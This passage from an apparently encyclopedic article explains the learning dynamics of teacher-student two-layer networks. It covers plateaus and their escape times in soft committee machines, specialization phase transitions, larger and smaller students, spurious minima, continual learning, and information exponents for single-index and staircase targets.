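On the plateau the average change in every overlap is zero, so the plateau is a fixed point of the equations. It attracts the student from most directions, but one kind of disturbance grows. In this disturbance, each student unit is paired with its own teacher unit. Its overlap with that teacher unit rises by a small amount r, and its overlaps with the other K − 1 teacher units each fall by r/(K − 1). The total overlap of each student unit, and of each teacher unit, stays the same.

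Substituting this disturbance into the equation for R produces several terms proportional to r. Two of them, one from the teacher's labels and one from the student's output, cancel exactly at the fixed point. The remaining term comes from the pull of teacher unit n on a student unit's overlap with it, which contains the factor

1/√(2(1 + Q) − R_in²)

This factor increases with R_in, so a student unit that already leans slightly towards a teacher unit feels a stronger pull towards it. The lean then grows in proportion to its size:

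dr/dα = (η/τ) r, with τ = (π/2K) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^(3/2)

For three hidden units τ is 21.7, and for many hidden units it approaches 2πK. At η = 0.1 the asymmetry therefore grows by a factor of e every 217 units of α, whereas the student reached the plateau in about six.

While the asymmetry is small, the error barely changes. It depends on a sum of functions of all the overlaps, in which the rises and falls cancel to first order, so any reduction in error is proportional to r². In the third row of the table, the student unit's favoured overlap is already 1.7 times its other overlaps, yet the error has fallen by only 5%. Saad and Solla also found that the student's vectors start to separate from one another later than their overlaps with the teacher do. On a loss curve, the plateau would therefore end well after the units had begun to specialize. This resembles silent alignment in linear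 networks, except that the linear student's weights are tiny during the plateau, while the committee machine's are sizeable and all alike.

The figures below come from the formulas above and, in the last column, from a formula discussed later. For large K, the fraction of variance that the plateau student leaves unexplained approaches 1 − 3/π, or about 4.5%.

| Units in each network | Cosine with each teacher unit on the plateau | Label variance unexplained on the plateau | τ | Largest learning rate |
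|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.5% | 15.2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 4.1% | 21.7 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 4.3% | 34.4 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 4.5% | 65.9 | 0.53 |

### How long it lasts

Since the asymmetry grows exponentially, the time it needs to reach a given size r₁ from a starting size r₀ is

(τ/η) ln(r₁/r₀)

A student that starts perfectly symmetric would never leave the plateau. In the worked example, an initial asymmetry r₀ of 0.01 takes about 500 units of α to reach 0.1, and each tenfold reduction in r₀ adds another 500. An initial asymmetry of 10⁻¹² therefore takes about 5,500 units, or about 5.5 million examples with 1,000 input dimensions. Zhou and colleagues trace the detailed study of this logarithmic law to Michael Biehl, Peter Riegler and others in the mid-1990s.

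Saad and Solla's initial values make the plateau look much longer than it would be for a student with ordinary random weights, because an overlap of 10⁻¹² is typical of random vectors only for d = 10²⁴. With r₀ close to the chance level of 1/√d, the plateau lasts about (τ/2η) ln d units of α, and the number of examples needed to leave it grows as d ln d.

The time is also inversely proportional to the learning rate η, and in the numerical solutions the plateau shortened about as much as predicted when η increased. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) shows that if the student has more units than the teacher, the plateau's length grows in proportion to K while its height stays the same.

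A little label noise helps the student escape the plateau. Saad and Solla, in *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks*, added Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the teacher's output and found that the growth rate of the asymmetry increases by an amount proportional to ησ². This shortens the plateau but raises its error. Larger amounts of noise keep the units alike for longer. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, slows the growth of the asymmetry. Above a certain strength, it makes the plateau stable, so the student never specializes. Saad and Solla found no case in which weight decay improved online training.

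### Convergence and the largest learning rate

Near the perfect solution, the equations for the remaining differences are linear. Each difference is a sum of exponentials, and two of their rates control how fast the student converges. One stays negative at every learning rate. The other becomes positive when η is too large, because the noise term then lengthens the student's vectors faster than the average correction can shorten them. Saad and Solla calculated the threshold to first order in 1/K, and their expression simplifies to √3π/K. Goldt and colleagues later gave the formula

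η_max = √3π / (K + 3/√5 − 1)

which is 1.63 for three units, against 1.81 from the first-order version. The threshold falls as K grows because all K units respond to the same error, so together they correct it many times over.

Below η_max and without label noise, the error decays exponentially to zero. With label noise, it levels off at about (√3/6π) ησ²K when η and σ² are both small. For K = 3, η = 0.2 and σ² = 0.1, this residual error is 0.0055. A lower learning rate reduces it but lengthens the plateau. Saad and Solla therefore recommended a fairly high constant rate until specialization begins and a decaying rate afterwards. In their simulations, the error fell fastest when the rate decayed as the inverse square root of the time since specialization.

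### When the equations are exact

The derivations of the 1990s replaced random changes by their averages without proving that this was allowed. In 2019 Goldt and colleagues supplied the proof. Their bound on the expected gap between an actual run and the equations has the form C(T)/√d for up to Td examples, where C(T) does not depend on d. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors, and any label noise is Gaussian and independent too.
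- The activation is bounded, and so are its first and second derivatives.
- The initial order parameters are bounded and not random.
- The numbers of hidden units, the noise level and the learning rates stay finite as d grows.

The proof uses two facts about a single update. Its average effect on the order parameters equals the right-hand side of the equations divided by d, with an error of order d^(−3/2), and its random part has a variance of order 1/d². Over Td updates, the errors in the average effect add up to order 1/√d. The variances add up to order 1/d, so the typical random deviation is also of order 1/√d. The theorem also covers trained output weights, which become additional order parameters.

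The first assumption excludes inputs with unequal variances, but *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) extends the analysis to them. The second excludes ReLU, which is unbounded, but *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2025) expands the activation in Hermite polynomials to derive the corresponding equations for a class of ReLU networks at any learning rate. It also compares the equations with simulations. The last assumption excludes very wide networks, where the number of overlaps grows without limit.

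The theorem gives less control over the plateau than over the rest of training. Near the plateau, a small difference between two students grows by a factor of e every τ/η units of α, so C(T) must grow at least this fast while the plateau lasts. A random start gives an asymmetry of about 1/√d, the same size as the deviations the theorem allows. The noise in a particular run may therefore affect exactly when the student escapes and which student unit pairs with which teacher unit. In practice, simulations agree well with the theory even in moderate dimensions. In the experiment of Goldt and colleagues at d = 784, the error curve of a single run nearly coincided with the numerical solution. A replication in ICLR Blogposts at the same d found small departures in the overlaps where the loss was falling most steeply.

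### Training on a fixed dataset

Online training never runs out of examples, so a student can leave the plateau by training longer. With a fixed dataset, the number of examples can determine whether the student specializes at all. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) studies this case with the methods of equilibrium physics. It analyzes the distribution of weights that a noisy training process eventually settles into, rather than following the weights over time. The probability of a set of student weights in this distribution is proportional to exp(−βP × training error), where P is the number of examples and 1/β, the temperature, measures the noise.

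They used the same erf units but fixed the length of every student vector at √d, and divided the output by √K. Their results are exact in the limit of high temperature, provided that P grows in proportion to 1/β. The training error and the test error ε are then equal, and the number of examples enters only through

ν = βP/(Kd)

The typical student minimizes νKε − s, where ε is the error and s is the logarithm, per input dimension, of the volume of weight space with the given overlaps. Specialized students have a lower error but occupy a much smaller volume. When ν is small, the difference in s outweighs the difference in error, so the typical student's units overlap equally with all teacher units.

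With two hidden units, specialization sets in continuously at ν ≈ 23.7. Above this value, the difference Δ between a unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and its overlap with the other grows as √(ν − 23.7). With three or more hidden units, Δ jumps, and a specialized and an unspecialized state are both locally stable over a range of dataset sizes.

| Hidden units | Specialized state first exists | Specialized state becomes the more probable | Unspecialized state disappears |
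|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Many (K) | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |

Biehl and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry. With two units, exchanging "own" and "other" only relabels the teacher's units, so Δ and −Δ describe equivalent students. With three or more units they are not equivalent, because a student unit that is more aligned with one teacher unit than with the rest differs from a student unit that is less aligned with it than with the rest.

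With many hidden units, a short calculation explains the jump. Specialization by Δ reduces the log of the available weight volume by −½ ln(1 − Δ²) per hidden unit, or about Δ²/2 when Δ is small. It also reduces the error by (2/π) arcsin(Δ/2) − Δ/π, or about Δ³/(24π). However large the dataset, the quadratic loss of log volume exceeds ν times the cubic reduction in error when Δ is small enough, so a slight specialization is never favored. A large one can be, and at ν = 69.1 the most probable Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.76, while the error falls from 0.015 to 0.009.

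The cubic gain comes from the cubic Hermite component of erf, which ReLU lacks. ReLU's gain begins with its quadratic component and equals about Δ²/(4π), so cost and gain grow at the same rate for small Δ and balance at ν = 2π. Specialization can therefore begin gradually. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, found continuous transitions for ReLU networks with any number of hidden units. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, put the threshold at about 2π when the teacher has far fewer units than inputs, and found that Δ² grows as 1 − 2π/ν above it. The activation can thus determine whether a student improves gradually with more data or all at once.

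The unspecialized state in this theory corresponds to the online plateau, and both become harder to escape as networks get wider. On a fixed dataset with erf units, a specialized state becomes more probable at about P = 69dK/β, but the unspecialized state survives until P reaches 4πdK²/β. A training run that starts unspecialized can therefore stay that way even with far more data than it takes to make specialization more probable. In online training, τ grows as K and the largest learning rate falls as 1/K, so at a fixed fraction of that rate the plateau also lengthens roughly as K².

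The high-temperature limit is a strong simplification. Biehl and colleagues tested its predictions by simulating networks with two and four hidden units in 50 input dimensions at β = 0.8, and the overlaps separated into two groups at large ν, as predicted. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft–Committee Machines* (Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, 1998) dropped the limit for networks with very many hidden units and again found a discontinuous transition. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik also trained students by stochastic gradient descent on fixed datasets, and the plateaus in those runs matched the equilibrium calculation. At zero temperature, Biehl and colleagues expected a number of examples of order Kd to determine the teacher completely, but noted that this would not guarantee a practical algorithm for finding it.

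## Students larger or smaller than the teacher, and students already trained

In practice, nobody knows how many features the labels depend on, so a student with exactly as many hidden units as its teacher is a special case. If the student has more units than the teacher (K > M), it can still reproduce the teacher, with L = K − M extra units. If it has fewer, some error must remain. A student may also start from weights learned on an earlier task instead of random ones.

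### Surplus units and noisy labels

When the labels are noiseless, the error of a larger student trained online still falls to zero, but eventually as a power of the training time rather than exponentially. With noisy labels, the effect of the extra units depends on which weights the student trains.

Goldt and colleagues first trained only the incoming weights of erf students and kept every output weight at one. For label noise of variance σ² and a small learning rate η, the error levels off at

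ε = (ησ²/2π)(L + M/√3)

M of the student units settle on one teacher unit each. The other L have nothing to match, so their ideal weight vectors are zero, but the noise in each label pushes them away from zero. The equations for the overlaps give the size of this effect for a single surplus unit. Near zero, an erf unit is almost linear with slope √(2/π), and its squared length Q follows

dQ/dα = −(4η/π)Q + (2/π)η²σ²

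Q settles at ησ²/2 and adds Q/π = ησ²/(2π) to the error, as in the formula. The weights of a matched unit deviate just as far from their ideal values, but the unit saturates on many inputs, where a small weight error hardly changes its output, so it adds less error by a factor of √3.

With a two-unit teacher, a student with five units ended with 3.6 times the error of a student with two. Weight decay did not help here either, and averaging over small batches did not change the pattern. Error also grew with student size when the inputs were images of handwritten digits. A student larger than its teacher had the lowest error only when the training set was fixed and small.

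Linear students show the same growth, with a final error of ¼ησ²K, so specialization is not the cause. The error of ReLU students also grew in proportion to L, but all their units kept sizeable overlaps with teacher units instead of splitting into matched and idle units. ReLU makes such sharing easy because its output scales with the length of the weight vector, so two copies of a teacher unit, each at half its length, add up to exactly that unit.

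The picture changes when the student trains both layers. Goldt and colleagues trained an erf student with five units on a teacher with two, whose output weights were both 4. Two student units aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other. The output weights in each group summed to about 4, so the student's output was a weighted average of several estimates of each teacher unit. The final error now fell as the student grew. For a teacher with one unit and output weight v, and a small learning rate, it is

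ε = ησ²v²/(2√3 πK)

The K in the denominator has the same effect as a lower learning rate. Each student unit has an output weight of v/K, which scales both the update to its incoming weights and the effect of that update on the output. Summed over all K units, the change in output from one noisy label is proportional to ηv²/K.

Large students did not always reach this solution. Some stayed for a long time on a plateau where their units were unevenly divided among the teacher units. The error there is only slightly higher, so the gradient is weak. In ReLU and linear students trained in both layers, the final error did not depend on K.

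### When a perfect fit forces a match

The results so far don't rule out that a larger ReLU student could fit the labels without matching the teacher's units. In *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, Tian (2020) proved, without assuming Gaussian inputs, that under certain conditions each teacher unit must have a matching student unit. The units in this analysis have biases, so each one switches on at a hyperplane that need not pass through the origin.

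Suppose that the gradient is zero on every training input separately, and not just on average. On all inputs that activate student unit k, the following must then hold:

Σ_j α_kj g(t_j·x) = Σ_i β_ki g(w_i·x)

Here α_kj is the product of the output weights of student unit k and teacher unit j, and β_ki is the same product for two student units. Each ReLU term is linear except for a bend along its own hyperplane. Only a student unit that bends along the same hyperplane can cancel the bend from teacher unit j, so some student unit must have the same direction and bias as unit j. The argument requires that no two teacher units bend in the same place, that α_kj is not zero, and that unit k is active on part of teacher unit j's hyperplane. The last condition is easier to meet in a larger student because more units might be active there. By similar reasoning, a student unit that matches no teacher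 unit ends with an output weight of zero if enough other units are active along its hyperplane.

In practice, gradients become small but not exactly zero. Tian showed that a student unit still comes within ε of teacher unit j if the gradient on every input is below a threshold proportional to α_kj ε. A teacher unit with a larger output weight has a higher threshold, so the student can match it while the gradients are fairly large. In an experiment with 20 teacher units of decreasing strength, the student matched the strongest quickly, while the weakest went unmatched for a long time. Students of the teacher's size stopped making progress despite long training, and larger ones matched more teacher units. Larger students also aligned better in every layer with a teacher that Tian had trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and then pruned.

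The theorem describes students whose gradients are already small on every input. It does not show that training produces such students, and label noise alone prevents online training from producing them.

### Students stuck in bad local minima

A student can also stop at a point where the average gradient is zero but the gradients on individual inputs are not. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained ReLU students on teachers with perpendicular units, using Gaussian inputs and output weights fixed at one. They ran gradient descent on the error averaged over all inputs, so neither noise nor a shortage of data could explain a failure. The table gives the share of 1,000 random starts that ended in a bad local minimum.

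| Teacher units | Student of the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

Safran and Shamir also proved that these minima exist for teachers with 6 to 20 units. Wherever a run stopped, they used exact arithmetic to bound the gradient, curvature and third derivatives, and concluded that a true local minimum lay within about two millionths of that point. The result holds in any higher input dimension. When the dimension is high, it also covers nearly all teachers with random weights, because their weight vectors are almost perpendicular.

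In the bad minimum for six units, five student units each have a cosine of 0.95 with a different teacher unit. The sixth has a cosine of −0.77 with the remaining teacher unit, so it points roughly the wrong way, and the other five lean towards that teacher unit to compensate. The error is only 0.025, or about 2.5% of the variance in the labels, so, as with the rotated student, it does not reveal the missing feature.

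Extra units give the student new directions to move in, which can turn a bad minimum into a saddle, from which the error can fall further. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that this happens for several infinite families of symmetric bad minima. One extra unit is enough for a family that is unchanged when the units and the input coordinates are permuted together, and two are enough for the others.

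### Extra width and the length of the plateau

Extra units remove bad minima much more effectively than they shorten the plateau. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that output the average of their squared hidden sums. The student's vectors start with length √d and tiny overlaps with the teacher. They first shrink to a common squared length of K/(K + 2) times d, and then the plateau begins.

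On the plateau, each overlap grows exponentially and independently of the others, at a rate of 8η/(KM) per unit of α. In numerical solutions, the learning rate that gave the fastest escape was proportional to K, which cancels the K in this rate. If r₀ is the typical starting overlap and t is the time rescaled to include the learning rate, the error has then fallen by the fraction

4r₀²(e^(16t/M) − 1) / (1 + 2/M − K/(K + 2))

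The student's width appears only in the formula's denominator, while the teacher's width sets the time scale. For three teacher units and r₀ = 0.01, the formula predicts that the error halves at t = 1.35 for a student with three units and at t = 1.26 for an infinitely wide one. In committee machines with erf units, extra width even lengthens the plateau.

A quadratic teacher's labels do not determine its individual units, so the students with zero error form a continuous family. For six student and three teacher units, this family has 12 dimensions. Bocchi and colleagues showed that training with a small learning rate ends at the member closest to the starting weights. If R₀ is the matrix of initial overlaps, the final matrix is

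R = √(K/M) R₀(R₀ᵀR₀)^(−1/2)

The random start therefore decides which mixture of teacher units each student unit computes.

### Smaller students: copying or averaging

A student with fewer units than its teacher cannot match them all. *Online Learning in Soft Committee Machines* (Saad and Solla, 1995) derives the equations for any K and M, so they apply to this case. *On-line learning of unrealizable tasks* (Scarpetta and Saad, 1999) derives a formula for the error that remains when the number of hidden units is large.

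The smallest example has one student unit and two perpendicular teacher units, all with erf activations and output weights of one. If the student unit copies a teacher unit, the error is 0.167, half that of a student that always outputs zero. If it points midway between the two, its best weight vector is their sum, t_1 + t_2, which gives an error of 0.030.

With several student units, some can copy while others average. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, studied this choice for perpendicular teacher units of equal strength and students with trainable output weights. They proved that the best single erf unit for imitating k teacher units has the weight vector that each of k student units has on the plateau at a small learning rate, with an output weight of k. Its error is therefore the plateau error:

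ε = (1/π)[k arcsin(1/2) − k² arcsin(1/(2k))]

This error is 0 for one teacher unit, 0.0116 for two, 0.0203 for three and 0.0284 for four, so each unit added to a group raises it by less than the one before. For erf units, the errors of separate groups add up because the products of their outputs average to zero. The total error is therefore lowest when all the surplus teacher units are in one group. With two student and four teacher units, copying one teacher unit and averaging the other three gives an error of 0.0203, while averaging two pairs gives 0.0232.

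Şimşek and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Among arrangements in which each student unit either copies one teacher unit or averages a group of them, the best has all but one student unit copying a teacher unit and the last averaging the remaining teacher units. The gradient is zero at all these arrangements, but it may also be zero at others, so the theorem does not identify the best student overall.

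They therefore ran gradient flow from 20 random starts for each pair of network sizes. When the ratio of student units to teacher units was below about 0.46, every run ended in the best copy-and-average arrangement. Above about 0.6, every run ended with each student unit approximately copying a different teacher unit, and none averaging the remaining teacher units. Between these ratios, both outcomes occurred. The approximate copies have the lower error only above about 0.75, so between 0.6 and 0.75 every run ended in the worse of the two solutions.

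ReLU students ended near similar arrangements, although the gradient at these arrangements is not exactly zero for ReLU. For distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, Şimşek and colleagues suggest starting the small network near the arrangement that suits its size. They leave open whether this advice holds for teachers whose units overlap or differ in strength.

### Adding one feature to a trained student

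Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a student that already has all but one of the features it needs. The teacher has m + 1 perpendicular ReLU units, and m of the student's m + 1 units equal teacher units from the start. The last student unit starts with a random direction and a tiny length, like a unit that earlier training left unused. In their model, the output weights learn so much faster than the incoming weights that they are always the best fit to the training data for the current incoming weights.

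This difference in speed preserves the old features. A ReLU unit whose incoming weight vector has a small length r needs an output weight of order 1/r to affect the output, and the gradient on its incoming weights is proportional to that output weight. A step of a given size also turns a short vector further than a long one. The short unit therefore turns about 1/r² times faster than a unit of length one, and in the limit of small r, only the new unit turns.

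Boursier and Flammarion proved that the new unit then converges to the missing teacher unit using a number of examples proportional to d, however many features the student already has. Training from scratch needs at least on the order of md examples. Convergence begins only after a delay proportional to m, because the old units' output weights initially offset part of the missing feature and leave the new unit little to fit. The theorem also requires d to be at least on the order of m². Bad local minima exist here too, but in high dimensions a random start is unlikely to lead to one.

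They compared training methods in a simulation with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples, fewer than half the teacher's 10,500 incoming weights. Training all weights at the same rate brought the training error almost to zero but distorted the old features and worsened the test error. Fitting the output weights first and then training everything only delayed the distortion. Training the output weights at a much higher rate than the incoming weights preserved the old features and gave a much lower test error, but took more passes over the data. Penalizing changes to the incoming weights worked about as well.

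Starting with perfect copies of the old features is an idealization. Boursier and Flammarion also ran simulations starting from a student trained on the earlier task, and the results were consistent with the theory.

### Learning from two teachers in turn

A student trained on a second task may lose what it learned from the first. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, modeled this by training an erf student online on one teacher and then on another. When the teacher changes, the student keeps its incoming weights but gets new output weights, and the old output weights are kept for testing on the first task. The equations for the overlaps still apply, with additional ones for the overlaps with the second teacher.

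In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student could represent both teachers perfectly. The similarity of the tasks is V, the cosine of the angle between the two teacher vectors. After the switch, the error on the first task rose most at intermediate values of V, as Vinay Ramasesh and others had observed in image classifiers. With identical teachers, the error rose quickly at first and then largely recovered. With perpendicular teachers, it began to rise only after a delay and rose less than at intermediate V. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can more easily keep perpendicular features apart by using a different unit for each.

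Greater similarity between the teachers (a higher V) made the error on the second task fall faster just after the switch, but the student then reached another plateau. Only students whose two teachers were nearly perpendicular escaped it during the run. A student starting from random weights learned the second teacher without difficulty, so the students that stayed on the plateau were worse off for having trained on a related task first.

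The student can use different units for different teachers only if the first task leaves one of them free. Jarvis and colleagues found that this depends on the initial weights, as it did in their linear network. When they trained two-unit students on a one-unit teacher, the outcome depended most on how unequal the two initial output weights were. One student unit learned the teacher and the other stayed idle when these weights were very unequal, but both units learned it when the weights were equal.

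This held for both erf and ReLU, whereas Goldt and colleagues had attributed the difference between idle and shared units to the activation function. Jarvis and colleagues produced a ReLU student with idle units and an erf student without them. Goldt and colleagues had also used different initial weight variances, 1 for erf and 1/√d for ReLU, so their comparison could not show whether the activation function or the initial weights caused the difference.

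When both units had learned the first teacher, training on the second task changed both, and forgetting decreased steadily as the tasks became more similar instead of peaking at intermediate similarity. The peak could also disappear when one unit was idle, if the new output weights started out large and unequal, because the student then reused the trained unit.

The initial weights also determined whether a common remedy for forgetting worked. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the first task. With one unit idle, a moderate penalty preserved the trained unit while the idle one learned the second teacher, and error was low on both tasks. When both units represented the first teacher, they were equally important, so a strong penalty prevented the student from learning the second task and a weak one let it forget the first.

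## Teachers with one or a few hidden directions

A student committee machine that starts from ordinary random weights leaves its plateau after roughly d ln d examples, where d is the input dimension. Some teachers with a single hidden unit take far longer to learn because of the function that connects the unit's weighted sum to the label. A target that depends on the input through one direction, y = f(t·x), is a single-index target, and f is its link function. A multi-index target depends on a few directions. In both cases the number of directions stays fixed as d grows, and the question is how many examples the student needs to find them.

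### One direction: a slow search and a quick descent

Let the student be one unit with the same link function, ŷ = f(w·x), let w and t have length one, and let the inputs be standard Gaussian. The matching score m is then simply the overlap w·t. By the Hermite identity, the error is

ε = Σ_j b_j (1 − m^j), with b_j = c_j²/j!

where b_j is the part of the label variance that comes from degree j. The student has d weights, but its error depends on one number. Under gradient flow that keeps w at length one, this number follows

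dm/dt = (1 − m²) Σ_j j b_j m^(j−1)

The sum is the size of the gradient, which points along t. The factor 1 − m² appears because the part of the gradient along w would only change the length of w. The right-hand side is positive for every m between 0 and 1, so a student with a small positive overlap meets no bad local minima and always reaches the teacher eventually.

The difficulty is the start, where m is about 1/√d. The lowest degree present in f dominates the sum there, and if that degree is k,

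dm/dt ≈ k b_k m^(k−1)

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, named k the information exponent. It is 1 for ReLU and the sigmoid, which have linear components, and 2 for z² and |z|. Small changes to a function can change its exponent. For example, z³ equals He_3 + 3He_1 and has exponent 1, while z³ − 3z is He_3 itself and has exponent 3. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives z²e^(−z²) as an example with exponent 4. This function is even, so its linear and cubic components are zero. Its quadratic component, the average of z²e^(−z²)(z² − 1), is also zero because the factor e^(−z²) turns the Gaussian average into one with variance 1/3, under which z⁴ and z² both average 1/3.

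The solution of the growth equation depends strongly on k:

- For k = 1, the overlap grows at a constant rate and reaches a fixed size in a time that does not depend on d.
- For k = 2, it grows exponentially, which takes a time of about ln d / (4b_2).
- For k ≥ 3, it takes a time of about d^((k−2)/2) / (k(k−2)b_k).

With k = 4, d = 1,000 and b_4 = 1, the last formula gives 125 units of time. The student takes 94 of them to double its overlap from 0.03 to 0.06. Once the overlap is large, the powers of m no longer matter much and the student reaches the teacher quickly. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore divide training into a search phase and a descent phase. The search phase ends with weak recovery, meaning an overlap that does not shrink to zero as d grows.

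### Why noise forces small steps

If online SGD could follow gradient flow with steps of a fixed size, the search for k = 4 would take only about d steps. Noise rules this out. A single example changes w by ηax, where η is the learning rate and a is a number of order one that depends on the student's error on that example. The vector x has length about √d and is nearly perpendicular to both w and t. Scaling w back to length one after the step therefore shrinks the overlap by about η²a²dm/2, while the signal increases it by ηkb_k m^(k−1) on average. The signal wins only if η is smaller than about m^(k−2)/d. At the starting overlap of 1/√d, this means

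η below about d^(−k/2) for k ≥ 2

For k = 1 the limit on the step size is about 1/d, because the overlap soon becomes sizeable. Dividing the time gradient flow needs by the step size gives the number of examples, which is d for k = 1, d ln d for k = 2, and d^((k−2)/2) × d^(k/2) = d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3.

Each example also pushes the overlap itself up or down at random by an amount of order η. The average push towards the teacher is much smaller at the start, about 0.0001η for k = 4 and d = 1,000, so the signal emerges only after a very large number of examples. The random pushes add up to about η√n after n examples. With η = d^(−k/2) and n = d^(k−1), their sum is of order 1/√d, as large as the starting overlap, so different runs of the search take visibly different times.

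Ben Arous and colleagues made this argument rigorous for online SGD that rescales w after every step. Their theorem covers any link function whose derivative grows no faster than a polynomial, and it allows noisy labels. For k = 1, the overlap tends to one if the number of examples is large compared with d. For k = 2, a little more than d(ln d)² examples are enough, and for k ≥ 3, a little more than d^(k−1)(ln d)². The overlap stays close to zero throughout training with far fewer than d examples for k = 1, d ln d for k = 2, or d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. For k ≥ 3, this last result assumes steps about as small as the noise argument requires. For larger steps, they rule out success only below about d^(k/2) examples.

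The table applies these results to d = 1,000. The times are for gradient flow when the link function is the kth Hermite polynomial, scaled to variance one. The last column leaves out constants and, for k ≥ 3, logarithms.

| Information exponent | Link functions | Search: time from overlap 0.03 to 0.5 | Descent: time from 0.5 to 0.9 | Examples for online SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, sigmoid, z³ | 0.5 | 0.9 | d = 1,000 |
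| 2 | z², absolute value | 1.5 | 0.6 | d ln d ≈ 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 10 | 0.6 | d² = 1 million |
| 4 | z²e^(−z²) | 125 | 0.7 | d³ = 1 billion |

The descent takes at most on the order of d examples for any k, so when k ≥ 2 and d is large, the student uses nearly all its data on the search. Ben Arous and colleagues simulated this with d = 3,000. From random starts, they gave the student 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and the search used almost all of them. When they started the student at an overlap of 0.5, it converged rapidly for both link functions, and the runs closely followed the noiseless prediction.

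The theorem assumes a positive starting overlap, which half of all random starts have. The sign makes no difference for even link functions, but if k is odd and at least 3, a negative overlap rises towards zero and stalls there because the gradient vanishes. In a student with many units, about half start with a positive overlap.

These sample requirements come from the training method, not from a shortage of information in the data. According to *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025), a number of examples proportional to d is enough to determine the direction under general conditions, but the method that achieves this is impractical because it compares a vast number of candidate directions. Online SGD on a smoothed version of the error needs only about d^(k/2) examples. Using each example more than once can lower the exponent itself, down to a limit called the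 generative exponent, which is 1 or 2 for every polynomial link function, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes.

### A student with a different activation

So far the student has used the teacher's own link function. If the student instead uses a different activation g, the product of the two functions' Hermite coefficients replaces b_j in the growth equation. These products can be zero or negative. Ben Arous and colleagues describe three outcomes.

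The student still finds the teacher if the first nonzero product is positive and no later term reverses the pull. It gets only part of the way if, for example, the degree-two product is positive and the degree-four product is equally large but negative. The pull on the overlap m is then proportional to m − 2m³ and vanishes at m = 0.71, where the student stays for a very long time. If the first nonzero product is negative, the student fails to find the teacher because zero overlap is a minimum of the error. In the simpler case of a linear unit trained on z² − 1, the student also fails because the error does not depend on m, so w wanders at random.

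Wider students are less prone to these failures. Their output weights can have either sign, so if the product has the wrong sign for one unit, it may have the right sign for others.

### Several directions: staircases and leaps

With several hidden directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. The simplest setting has inputs whose d entries are independently +1 or −1, and a target that depends on a few of them, z_1 to z_P. The student doesn't know which ones. Any such target is a weighted sum of products of distinct z's. Consider these two:

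staircase: z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4

single product: z_1z_2z_3z_4

Both depend on the same four inputs and have degree four. Take a student unit σ(w·x) with small weights, and let w_i be its weight on z_i. A label component z_1z_2z_3z_4 pulls on w_4 with an average strength proportional to the average of z_1z_2z_3z_4 · σ′(w·x) · z_4. Since z_4² = 1, this is the average of z_1z_2z_3 σ′(w·x), which is roughly proportional to w_1w_2w_3. The same calculation for each term of the staircase gives the main pulls:

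- on w_1, from z_1: a constant
- on w_2, from z_1z_2: proportional to w_1
- on w_3, from z_1z_2z_3: proportional to w_1w_2
- on w_4, from all four: proportional to w_1w_2w_3

At the start, all the weights are about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000, and only w_1 has a large gradient. As w_1 grows, w_2 begins to grow, and then w_3 and w_4. If every constant of proportionality is one, the weights grow to leading order as t, t²/2, t⁴/8 and t⁸/128. They all become sizeable within a time that does not depend on d, so the student needs only on the order of d examples.

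For the single product, all four weights have to grow together. Each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three, which at the start is about d^(−3/2), or 0.00003 for d = 1,000. If the weights are equal, they follow the growth equation for a single direction with information exponent 4, and the student needs about d³ examples.

A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved in *The merged-staircase property* that a wide two-layer student trained on a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d can learn a target to any accuracy only if the target has this property. The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of the terms' coefficients.

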